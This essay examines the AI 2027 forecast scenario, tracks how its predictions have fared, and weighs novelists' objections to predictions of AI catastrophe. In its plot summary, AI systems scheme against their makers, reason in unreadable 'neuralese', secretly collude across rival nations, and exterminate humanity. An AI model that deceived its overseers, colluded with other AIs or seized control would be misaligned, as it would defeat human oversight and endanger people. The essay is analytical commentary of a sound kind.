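The leading American company is OpenBrain, an invented firm that stands in for whichever real one is ahead. Its Chinese rival is DeepCent. In 2025 AI agents are clumsy and expensive. OpenBrain builds enormous data centres and concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. By early 2026 this AI lets the company improve its methods 50% faster. In mid-2026 China's leader begins to merge the country's AI companies into a single effort. By the end of that year junior programmers are struggling to find work, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington.

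Events speed up in 2027. In February, Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2, the huge file of numbers that makes up the model. In March, the company develops Agent-3, which thinks in "neuralese", long strings of numbers that people cannot read. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. By June, the company makes a year's worth of progress in its methods every month. In September, it develops Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and, unlike the earlier models, is willing to scheme against its makers. Evidence of the scheming leaks, and the story then splits into two branches.

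In the "race" ending, China is only months behind, so OpenBrain makes a half-hearted attempt to correct Agent-4 and carries on. The American and Chinese AIs then negotiate a peace and build a joint successor, Consensus-1, which secretly serves the two AIs. Robots build more robots, and living standards rise sharply. When humans get in its way, Consensus-1 releases a plague, and drones kill the survivors. Consensus-1 keeps some engineered, human-like creatures that sit at desks and approve of everything it does.

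In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain and the government give up part of their lead to replace Agent-4 with Safer-1, a weaker model whose reasoning people can follow. Its successors grow more capable, and by Safer-4 they have a superintelligence that does what its makers want. This ending also includes a deal with the Chinese AI, but this time people survive and prosper, and humans and AI expand into space together with America in charge.

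### Reading it as a novelist would

An editor who received AI 2027 as a manuscript would probably comment first on the characters' motives. The main characters are two countries, two companies and a series of AIs, and no human's personality affects events for long. The American president worries that the AIs are flattering him before betraying him, as people have done. China's leader distrusts software companies. Agent-4, one of the AIs, has the fullest psychology. It likes succeeding at tasks and regards everything else as an annoying constraint, much as a profit-seeking chief executive regards regulations.

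The race ending depends on that portrait. The AI Futures Project admits that researchers have no consensus about what goals such an AI would develop, and that it chose one hypothesis because the project had to be concrete. A different hypothesis might leave Agent-4 with no reason to kill anyone. By contrast, the person who leaks the evidence against Agent-4, and so gives the story its turning point, has no name or motive. OpenBrain had been removing people sympathetic to AI safety because it feared a leak, so the leak needs an explanation.

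A reader can also check which institutions act. The White House, the Defense Department, the Chinese leadership and both countries' spies act repeatedly. Up to September 2027, neither Congress nor the courts change the plot. OpenBrain's competitors call for regulation in July 2027, but their attempt gets only one sentence and fails because OpenBrain already has the president's support. Someone in the cabinet suggests nationalising the company, but others think it premature. Britain's AI safety institute sees nothing because its agreement with OpenBrain covers only models released outside the company.

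Each of these failures is believable, but the race goes on only because all of them happen. The scenario gives far more detail about how the AIs get faster than about why nobody stops them. Readers who know how legislatures or courts work could improve that second part without knowing anything about AI.

The people whom AI affects are largely missing from the scenario. The public appears in a protest and in a poll, in which 25% approve of OpenBrain and 60% disapprove. By July 2027, 10% of Americans consider an AI "a close friend". A novelist might write a whole book about one of them, but the scenario moves on in the next sentence to start-ups that promise to disrupt white-collar work. Most countries have no part in it either. These omissions matter because people who have befriended an AI or lost their jobs to one can vote, and so can affect the outcome.

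After that, a reader can list what must be true for the plot to work. One assumption is that AI can keep speeding up AI research. In AI 2027, OpenBrain improves its methods three times as fast in January 2027, ten times as fast in June and 50 times as fast in September. Overall progress speeds up by less, because about half of it comes from adding computing power, which automated research does not speed up. AI 2027 also accepts that research has limits. If human researchers would run out of improvements after five to ten years, researchers working 100 times as fast would run out after 18 to 37 days. The plot therefore depends on enough improvements being left to find, which is the fourth step of Good's argument. AI 2027 puts numbers on that step, but it remains doubtful.

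The authors also assume that the AIs' reasoning becomes unreadable because they think in neuralese instead of English. When they wrote the scenario, they knew of no leading company that used neuralese in its best models, but they predicted that it would become worthwhile by April 2027. They write that if AIs still reason in mostly honest English when they automate research, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story will be "importantly different and more optimistic". It would help if every scenario marked its main assumptions this clearly.

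Finally, a novelist would look for a device that arrives just in time to solve the problem. In the good ending, that device is the Safer series. In April 2027, OpenBrain's researchers can't set an AI's goals directly or check whether their training has worked. Fairly soon afterwards, they have a line of models that leads to an obedient superintelligence. Being able to read a model's reasoning might help them catch it lying, but that doesn't explain how they give a superintelligence the right goals.

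Another reason for caution is that the team wrote the race ending first and the slowdown ending afterwards. They say they were not trying to reach any particular ending, but that applies only to the race. They wrote the slowdown because they wanted a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. The race ending is therefore better evidence of where they think their assumptions lead, although it also has a convenient plot device, in which two AIs built by enemies make a secret agreement and both keep it.

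### The "fan fiction" charge

The linguist Emily Bender, who hosts *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000* with the sociologist Alex Hanna, complains that AI 2027 is disguised fan fiction. In *AI Doomerist Fandoms and Why We Call it Fan Fiction*, Bender (2025) explains that writers of fan fiction borrow someone else's world and characters. Their readers already know that world, so the writers don't have to explain it. Bender thinks AI 2027 makes sense only to readers familiar with a future that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and like-minded thinkers laid out. She has nothing against fan fiction, but objects to people presenting it as original and factual, especially on a polished website meant to influence policymakers.

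She is right that the plot is largely inherited. The self-improving machine comes from Good, and Vinge had already described a race that no country dares to leave. But a premise can be old and still be true. A reader can fairly test the charge by picking a step in the story and asking whether the authors' argument for it could persuade someone outside the fandom.

*Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), a broader attack on speculation about AI, contains two objections that are useful when reading a scenario. First, Grba complains that Bostrom described how a superintelligent program might take over the world without explaining how the program would come to exist. AI 2027 does much better on this point, since most of its story is about how an AI that is good at coding becomes a superintelligence, and its authors published separate research papers on the timing. Second, Grba sees no reason why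 software built to pursue a fixed goal would decide that it wanted to dominate. AI 2027's authors reply that training rewards success at difficult tasks and can check honesty only in a few areas, so an AI may learn to value success and merely appear honest.

Outsiders can examine that argument and reject it if they find it weak. Bender's charge is strongest against the longer jump from an AI that likes succeeding at research to one that exterminates humanity. Readers who don't know the older literature will find that jump more surprising than readers who do.

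### Why detail persuades

Yudkowsky's complaint that a single short title can hide dozens of guesses has experimental support. In their 1983 paper *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken and very bright woman who had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% of the students chose the second answer, an error known as the conjunction fallacy, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller and so the second answer cannot be more probable.

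Another of their experiments is closer to reading a scenario. At a 1982 conference, they asked 115 professional forecasters and analysts about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely break off diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then break off relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the break in relations and 0.47% for both events. The invasion gave people a reason for the break, so the less likely story seemed more than three times as likely. Each person saw only one version, just as someone who reads AI 2027 does not usually read a vaguer version beside it.

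The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. People make it less often when they count cases. In a question about heart attacks in a health survey, 65% of respondents made the mistake when asked for percentages, but only 25% did when asked how many of 100 men fitted each description. A reader can do the same with a scenario by imagining 100 futures and asking how many still match the story after each step.

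| Steps so far | Futures left if each step is 90% likely | Futures left if each step is 80% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 80 |
| 4 | 66 | 41 |
| 8 | 43 | 17 |
| 12 | 28 | 7 |

A scenario with twelve steps will probably go wrong somewhere even if each step has a 90% chance of happening, which feels close to certain. If each step has an 80% chance, the scenario will almost certainly go wrong. AI 2027 has many more than twelve steps.

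Kokotajlo accepts this. His co-author Eli Lifland says in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that vague statements are more likely to be true, but detail gives people specific hypotheses to consider, even when a particular one is unlikely. Kokotajlo told Collier that writing out the steps can change the writer's mind. A possibility that sounded crazy may make sense at every stage, or one that seemed plausible may have plot holes that he can't fix.

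The table is also correct only if the steps are independent, and in most scenarios they are not. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI can greatly speed up AI research. If it can, each of the twelve steps is 98% likely, and if it can't, each is only 58% likely. Taken alone, each step still has a 90% chance of happening. But the chance that all twelve happen is now about 63%, because they all depend on the same fact. The reader should instead multiply the chances of each step given that all the earlier ones have happened. Someone estimating how likely China is to steal an AI model should first assume, as in the story, that the model is worth stealing.

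An outcome can also be much more likely than any one story about it. If ten routes lead to the same disaster, each has a 3% chance, and no two can happen together, the disaster has a 30% chance. Disproving one route would lower that only slightly. This defence has limits, because each of the other routes needs its own argument, and many routes also lead to a future without a disaster.

Reading several scenarios is a simple way to avoid being swayed too much by one. The AI Futures Project offered $2,500 for any good alternative to its own scenario. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank CFG, sets out five scenarios, from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion, so that policymakers can see which policies would work in all of them.

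Writing a story by choosing the most likely next step can also make it too fast. Imagine a story with four steps, each of which takes three months half the time, six months 30% of the time and two years the remaining 20%. Three months is the most likely length of every step, so the writer finishes the story in a year. But all four steps will be that quick only one time in 16, and on average they will take 32 months, because a step can run years late but can't finish years early. AI 2027 added a note in November 2025 to say that 2027 had been the most likely single year for human-level AI, and that the median forecasts, the dates by which it was thought to have a 50% chance of arriving, were somewhat later.

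### How the scenario has fared

The model behind the dates had problems from the beginning, and in June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of it. Much of the forecast comes from the assumed shape of the growth curve and little from the data. One version of the model assumed that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the next takes 3.6, and any number of doublings will fit within 40 months. AI therefore reaches an infinite time horizon on a fixed date, and the starting point matters little. Ten doublings take 26 months and 20 take 35, so an AI that begins a thousand times worse reaches the same level only nine months later.

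In July 2025 the team moved its median back by a year and a half, and it later found that a graph on the website had shown the wrong curve. In August 2026 the team wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that the method has "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what time horizon would amount to automating a programmer's job, or whether any finite one would. The team now relies mainly on estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers.

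The scenario has done better than the model. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that their numerical measures were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, so ten months of reality covered six and a half months of the story. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with a predicted $18 billion. They had expected a score of 85% on a well-known coding test by mid-2025, but the best was 74.5%. They had also imagined the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real lead was two months at most.

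Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the authors chose to average these results by category. This counts in their favour, because averaging the individual predictions would have given a higher score, 75%.

The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that even 65% was flattering, because it mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centre construction. The authors estimated that AI was speeding up AI software research by only 17% of what they had predicted for that point. This was a serious criticism, since the whole plot depends on that speed-up. One of the authors replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction, and revenue is harder to dismiss than a test score.

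As more data came in, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their figure to about 75% in July 2026, and the August update gave a range of 70 to 90%. Part of the rise may come from a change in the list of predictions, because by August the team had dropped those about mid-2025 test scores, where it had done badly. Johannes Haus, a consultant, runs an independent tracker that divides the scenario into 66 testable claims. The tracker's figure stood at about 70% until late 2026.

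Reality then overtook the scenario on how much AI speeds up AI research, one of the measures where reality had lagged furthest behind. METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the increase. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of AI 2027 on this measure. Under their newer model, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive assumptions.

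The team's expectations have moved a long way in both directions since publication. The changes are easy to follow in its regular reports, such as AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), although the milestone being forecast differs between reports.

| Date | What the team expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | A superhuman coder in March 2027 in the story; Lifland's own median was 2030 |
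| February 2026 | AI that could replace all of a company's programmers in 2029 (Kokotajlo) or the early 2030s (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | The same milestone in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | A 50% chance before 2029 of AI that could replace all of a company's AI researchers (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | That AI probably in 2027 (all the forecasters), and a 35 to 65% chance before 2028 of AI that can do all white-collar work |

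The forecasters are therefore back at the dates in their story. They give several reasons, including simple projections of recent trends, which mostly point to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but the biggest was METR's estimate for one company. METR would not be surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to three times the old one, and at the bottom of that range real progress would be behind the story again. Forecasters should change their forecasts when the evidence changes, but Kokotajlo's date for automating programmers moved by more than a year in a few months, so readers should treat any single date from the team as uncertain by at least that much.

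AI 2027 can be compared with other forecasts, a comparison that was missing for the Big Three. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scores several groups' forecasts of 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of predicting world events, were among those who underestimated it most. AI experts were closer but still too slow, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd's questions differed from those in AI 2027, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Still, AI 2027, though somewhat too fast, was a better guide to this period than most of the forecasts that were too slow.

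Its record on people and governments is much worse. In their August update, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead call the section "China Wakes Up" a miss, since they see no sign that China has merged its AI projects. Their largest error was about how prominent AI would become in the public mind. The survey they had chosen showed no progress, though they suspect it was a poor measure. MIT Technology Review reached a similar verdict in December 2026, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Finds "AI 2027" Forecast Broadly on Track for Capabilities* (2026). The magazine found the scenario largely right about revenue, data centre spending, coding and hacking, but badly wrong about society, the economy and regulation. Those are also the areas where a novelist finds the fewest characters and the least explanation.

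### What AI 2040 changes

In July 2026 the team released another long scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A* (AI Futures Project), which it describes as "a recommendation, not a prediction". Alexander calls it a wish list in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). In this story superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a deal that bans runaway intelligence explosions and lets each side verify that the other is complying. In this scenario, the world then spends a cautious decade solving alignment and spreading the technology's power widely. Even so, the economy roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans have paid work.

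A plan is better judged by whether it would work and whether anyone would carry it out than by how many of its predictions come true. Plan A improves on the good ending of AI 2027 in one important way, by giving researchers ten years to solve alignment, but the treaty is now the convenient plot device. A reader commenting on the announcement pointed out that the plan requires political leaders to accept by 2028 that a race to superintelligence is under way and that dealing with it means dealing with China. The same reader asked why a government that alarmed would not take over the AI companies, which the plan does not consider. In the *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, another reader doubted that politicians would get far with a document that discusses acausal trade, a theory about how agents might cooperate without communicating.

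The plan would be harder to carry out under the team's more recent forecasts. In Plan A, presidential candidates are still trying out ideas about AI in 2028. Lifland and colleagues now expect that by then a company would probably rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. They want the whole industry to pause first and the governments to negotiate afterwards.

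## Weighing novelists' objections to predictions of AI catastrophe

Fiction writers who reject predictions of AI catastrophe tend to mix two kinds of objection. Some are factual claims, such as that a computer can't make itself smarter, which new evidence can support or weaken. Others are about priorities, such as that Google's market power deserves more attention than a superintelligence nobody has built. A new AI model can change how urgent each danger looks, but it can't refute an objection about priorities. Ted Chiang makes both kinds of objection, sometimes in the same essay.

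### Doom as a portrait of capitalism

At the end of 2017, BuzzFeed asked several writers, including Chiang, about the forces that had shaped the year. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* begins with an example Elon Musk gave a reporter, in which an AI whose job is to pick strawberries keeps redesigning itself to pick more, until it destroys civilisation and covers the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang wrote that most people find this absurd, and he wanted to explain why so many technologists don't.

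Chiang considers superintelligence a very vague idea. It could as easily be a benevolent genie, or a mathematician proving theorems too abstract for humans to follow. Yet technologists imagine something that pursues one goal, grows exponentially, wipes out its competitors and has no off switch. Chiang recognises this as the way a technology start-up behaves, or would like to, and concludes that Silicon Valley has created "a devil in their own image". He thinks the fear is probably genuine. If the warnings were a trick to distract the public, he would expect Mark Zuckerberg to issue the loudest ones, but Zuckerberg was complacent about AI. Still, Chiang doesn't think the sincerity of the fear makes the threat real.

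Days later, in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, the talk in which he made his forecast about phones, Stross told an audience in Leipzig that corporations are "very old, very slow" AIs that arrived some time between 1553 and 1844. The law treats them as persons, they pursue goals, and they carry on when any of their people are replaced. Stross compared them to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns all the metal in the solar system into paperclips because it has no other goal. A carmaker's stated goal is to make cars and an insurer's is to sell policies, but each must also bring in revenue to survive, and some companies find it easier to change the law than to improve the product.

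Cory Doctorow wrote on Boing Boing that he, Chiang and Stross all held this view. Stross blamed much of the harm on the 1995 decision to fund the web with advertising. Doctorow disagreed, because he thought companies under the same pressure to grow would also have spoiled a web funded by small direct payments.

Scott Alexander, who later helped write AI 2027, replied to Chiang in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agreed that superintelligent machines would resemble companies in pursuing a narrow goal and ignoring most of what people value. But he didn't see how this likeness showed that such machines were impossible. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, but nobody concludes from this that engineers will never build one. Hollywood celebrities campaign against global warming, but Hollywood's own scandals aren't evidence about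 the climate.

Alexander also disputed the history, pointing out that the modern form of the worry came from Nick Bostrom, at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking then took it up before the technology billionaires did. He could have gone back further, since I. J. Good was already worrying about the aims of such machines in 1959, before Silicon Valley had its name.

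His logic is sound, but it answers only part of the essay. One of his readers, komponisto, pointed out that Chiang was mainly arguing that capitalism is dangerous, which could be true whether or not AI is too. Another, Sniffnoy, noticed that Chiang did make one direct argument about AI, that superintelligence could take almost any form. That argument is weak because one dangerous form is enough to cause a disaster, and a harmless machine that does mathematics in one laboratory does nothing to stop a different machine in another.

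Chiang's most interesting argument concerns what he calls insight, the ability to step back and ask whether one's course of action is a good idea. He found it odd that an AI could solve problems beyond any human and still lack an ability that nearly every adult has. The usual reply is that such a machine might ask the question and answer yes, because it would judge the idea by its own goal. A machine built to pick strawberries could know that people don't want the strawberries and still have no reason to change course.

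Chiang's comparison with corporations, which he uses to explain the fear away, supports this reply because corporations are a well-documented case of misalignment. People with plenty of insight run them, and he says that capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. Alexander adds that Facebook's staff know people enjoy meaningful friendships offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. If an organisation full of thoughtful people can pursue a harmful goal for years, intelligence alone won't make a machine pursue a good one.

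Stross comes close to admitting this. He says that governments restrain corporations mainly through regulators, but sometimes the industry captures the regulator, and sometimes the law arrives too late. European rules on website cookies would have been useful in 1993 or 1996 but didn't appear until 2011, by which time companies had other ways to track people. He adds that such mechanisms are "even worse against true AIs", which develop too fast for the law. Anyone who accepts his account of corporations as slow AIs therefore has good reason to fear fast ones. Stross differed from the researchers in believing that no such AI was coming soon.

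The analogy has limits. A company needs people, who can resign, leak documents or go to prison. Regulation has also worked, given enough time. Stross notes that in the 1930s brakes on all four wheels were an optional extra, and that cars are now much safer, although they still kill about one and a quarter million people a year. Regulators might not have decades to correct a fast AI. But the history of corporations doesn't show that a machine with the wrong goal would exterminate anyone.

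Chiang's factual claim that the fears reflect "the inability of technologists to conceive of moderation as a virtue" is now easier to test. In November 2026, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published confidential measurements from the company in *Perplexity and Intelligence* to help the industry agree on safety limits. He proposed that laboratories stop at each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with the equivalent figures from Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, and wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Evidently some technologists can conceive of moderation, but it will be harder to maintain while a competitor catches up, and Chiang's suspicion of companies is still reasonable on that question.

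### Work, blame and the bubble

In a 2021 interview, excerpted in *Ted Chiang: Fears of Technology Are Fears of Capitalism*, Chiang said that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism". In his view, people are afraid of what employers and companies will do to them with a technology. In October 2026, he told Charlie Jane Anders that it is easy to see how AI helps capital against labour but very hard to see how it could do the reverse. He also endorsed the writer Ali Alkhatib's description of AI as a political project to move authority from individuals to centralised powers. Chiang likes this description because AI's promoters insist that it is only a tool, like a hammer, while promising that it will transform the world in a way no hammer could.

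Doctorow develops the economic side in his 2026 book, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*. In automation theory, a centaur is a person whom a machine assists, while a reverse centaur is a person who serves the machine, such as a driver whose pay and route an algorithm controls. Doctorow argues that investors are paying for AI because they expect it to produce more reverse centaurs and fewer employees.

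In the Salon interview *AI doomerism is misplaced*, Doctorow explains why AI need not work for people to lose their jobs to it. A share is a claim on a company's future earnings, so investors pay much more for a company that is growing. A company that already dominates its market can't grow much there, and its shares will fall unless it can promise something new. AI companies promise to replace workers, which employers find irresistible. Investors who doubt that AI can do the work can still profit if they think salesmen can convince employers that it will, and if they sell their shares in time. Workers whose employers are convinced lose their jobs whether or not AI can do them. Doctorow put the bubble at $700 billion when he wrote the book and $1.4 trillion by the time of the interview, and he wants it to burst as soon as possible because a bigger one will do more damage.

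He makes a similar argument about weapons. He says the most dangerous military use of AI so far has been as an "accountability sink", something to blame for a decision that people wanted to make anyway. If an army bombs a hospital, he wants its commanders tried for war crimes whether or not a computer chose the target. As a boy he loved *WarGames*, a film in which a computer nearly starts a nuclear war because it thinks it is playing a game. But he recalls that people's real fear at the time was that an automatic system would mistake a flock of seagulls for missiles. Any automatic trigger for nuclear weapons is dangerous, whether or not it has a mind.

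These arguments are mostly about priorities, and the evidence on AI's abilities affects them differently. Doctorow's case depends partly on AI doing the work badly, so it gets weaker as AI improves. Chiang's remark about labour gets stronger, because an employer with a machine that can do the job has even less need to bargain with workers.

Doctorow also objects to warnings about AI on tactical grounds. He thinks that critics who call AI extraordinary, even extraordinarily evil, help its salesmen, who can cite them to investors who doubt its power. This may well be true, and it is a reason to phrase warnings carefully, but it doesn't make them false, just as a doctor's account of what a weapon does to people would still be accurate if an arms dealer quoted it.

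The priorities conflict in places. Doctorow opposes a moratorium on AI. A treaty against superintelligence would not help underpaid drivers, and a better contract for drivers would not help anyone detect a model that was deceiving its makers. But the two concerns share a cause. One of Alexander's readers, yodelyak, argued that the companies most likely to build an uncontrollable AI are those that put money first, so making companies behave better is part of the solution.

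### Whether a computer can make itself smarter

Chiang's other well-known objection is about facts. In "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter," published in *The New Yorker* in March 2021, he attacked the idea of an intelligence explosion, the fourth step in Good's argument. The University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* quotes him as saying that the idea becomes "less plausible" the more one examines its assumptions.

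His best example is the compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions a computer can run. Some compilers produce faster programs than others, and a compiler is itself a program, so it can translate its own code. Suppose a programmer has a poor compiler and writes the code for a better one.

1. The poor compiler translates the new code. The result produces fast programs but runs slowly itself, because a poor compiler made it.
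2. This slow version then translates its own code. The result produces fast programs and also runs fast.
3. The fast version translates the same code again and produces an exact copy of itself.

The compiler has improved itself once and can't do so again. Any further gain requires a person to think of a better design. Chiang argued that individual people don't improve themselves in a runaway loop either, but that a whole civilisation does improve itself recursively, as each generation inherits the tools and knowledge of the one before. In 2023 he told TIME that a computer that makes itself smarter is "a really interesting story idea", and that he found it jarring to hear people discuss it as something that would actually happen.

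In *Until Its Time Comes*, de Vries agreed that progress comes from civilisations and not from lone geniuses, but thought that a single mistaken assumption invalidated the essay's conclusion, because "there is more than one way to Rome". The compiler stops improving because it can only translate code, while inventing a better design is left to the programmer. An AI that writes code, runs experiments and learns from the results can do some of the programmer's work. Thousands of copies, working alongside people and building on one another's results, are more like a small civilisation than a lone genius. That leaves two factual questions: how much of the programmer's work AI can do, and whether each improvement makes the next one easier to find.

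On the first question, AI has improved a great deal since 2021. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's latest time horizons, measured at a 50% success rate. The best public models had reached about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours, on new, harder tasks, by November 2026. The figure was doubling about every 3.6 months.

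METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than its estimates of individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an estimate of 27 hours might really be anywhere from 12 to 62. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which could distort the trend too.

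Doctorow told Salon that AI is an ordinary technology, mostly a source of useful "plugins" like those in his word processor. That description of what AI can do is out of date, because AI programs can now do many hours of skilled work on their own, which is far more than translating someone else's design.

Longer time horizons don't show that AI is improving AI, because they could double on schedule even if humans did all the research. The data that OpenAI published in November are more relevant. In pretraining, the first stage of building a large language model, the model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined OpenAI's results for 13 models. On their logarithmic scale, loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then by 0.156 a year, about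 seven times as fast.

A sudden bend in the curve may show ordinary human work catching up after a delay, though one might also expect it if AI had begun to speed up its own development. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) recalls that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that one of its executives described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. gw doesn't insist on the catch-up explanation, but thinks anyone with a more exciting theory should have to disprove it first.

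Loss is also an imperfect guide to ability. Kaplan points out that it leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two broader measures of capability show no matching bend. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesised on 5 December that models differ in how well they use a long output to work through a problem, so better text prediction doesn't always bring an equal improvement in problem-solving.

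The most direct evidence against Chiang is the METR study behind AI 2027's revised dates, which estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mainly because of AI. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR also saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent a further speed-up. Anthropic has a formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which requires progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much. It told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already met it.

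Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Readers who distrust companies as much as Chiang does will want to see a second laboratory examined, with fewer redactions.

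Doubling the speed of research is also not enough to cause an explosion. If each new generation of AI makes research twice as fast, but the next improvement takes twice as much work to find, new generations will keep arriving at the same pace. An explosion requires AI's help to grow faster than the difficulty of the problems. METR did not find diminishing returns, which suggests that this may be happening, but one company's record over about a year can't show how long it would last.

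Chiang's strongest support now comes from tests of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks that METR added because they have no answer a computer can check. Models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning needs a clear signal of success, and a choice of research direction usually doesn't provide one, unlike a proof or a piece of code.

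AI has become very good at tasks with checkable answers but is still weak at work that depends on judgement, including designing useful tests. If people have to keep doing that work, they may slow the whole process, much as the programmer does in the compiler example. But at Anthropic, progress seems to have doubled despite this weakness. The claim in Chiang's title, that computers won't make themselves smarter, no longer holds, at least if "themselves" can include other models built with their help. His deeper claim, that no runaway improvement will follow, is still open, though the evidence of 2026 has made it harder to defend.

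### One revolution or several

Ada Palmer and Ken Liu, two novelists with an interest in history, object to treating AI as a new beginning. Palmer wrote the *Terra Ignota* novels and teaches early modern history at the University of Chicago, and Liu wrote *The Paper Menagerie*. The magazine Asterisk published an interview with them, *Six Gutenberg Revolutions in a Row* (Liu, Palmer and Erkers, 2026), in October 2026.

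Palmer says people in Silicon Valley ask her whether the world has had six Gutenberg revolutions in a row, ten years apart. She tells them it is going through just one, which is the computer revolution. The personal computer, the internet, the mobile phone, social media and generative AI are all stages of it, just as pamphlets and newspapers were later effects of the printing press. She thinks people who study only the past five years of Silicon Valley, rather than the past 20, will misunderstand what is happening.

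Much of Palmer's view is a matter of classification, and no new model could prove it wrong. It also doesn't settle how dangerous the latest stage is. The atomic bomb was one stage in a long history of explosives, and it still made wars between great powers far more dangerous. But Palmer's view does encourage people to expect the next stage to resemble the earlier ones, and METR's findings bear on that expectation. The printing press spread ideas that helped people build better presses, but people still had to design them. If AI now does much of the work of making better AI, the comparison with earlier stages fails on the point that worries the researchers most.

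Liu describes "the gradual mechanization of humans" over the past century or more. Forty years ago, he says, a customer service worker was a respected professional. Employers then gave staff scripts to follow, and it isn't difficult to replace a person reading from a script with a language model. In his account, employers had taken the meaning and dignity out of the work before language models arrived, and public anger at AI expresses a much older resentment.

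If Liu is right, AI should threaten the most scripted jobs first. Call centres fit that pattern, but AI is also especially good at programming and mathematics, which are among the least scripted kinds of work. METR's evidence suggests that it matters more whether a computer can check the result. Liu's point is still useful as a warning about priorities, because a company could keep future models under human control and still leave its workers with jobs that no one would want.

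Liu and Palmer both distrust talk of inevitability. Liu says that people who claim to be agents of history are often trying to justify their own power. Palmer says that histories that explain everything by great forces, like those that explain everything by great men, leave everyone else with no choices. This is a useful objection to scenarios in which nobody can stop an AI race, whether the author is an enthusiast or a pessimist. For example, Vernor Vinge's claim that competition makes it impossible to prevent superhuman machines may be correct, but it also gives an excuse to anyone who would rather not try to prevent them.

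### An ecology of competing machines

Neal Stephenson is more hopeful about dangerous AI than most of the researchers, but more worried about students using AI for homework. In *Remarks on AI from NZ*, a talk he gave at a private event in New Zealand, he starts by observing that people have always lived among other intelligences, namely animals. He compares animals by how much humans matter to them, how well they understand human minds and how much harm they can do. He likens chatbots such as ChatGPT to lapdogs, which are acutely tuned to their owners. He expects more useful AIs that resemble sheepdogs, as well as some like ravens, which know about people but don't much care about them, and some like dragonflies, which don't know that people exist.

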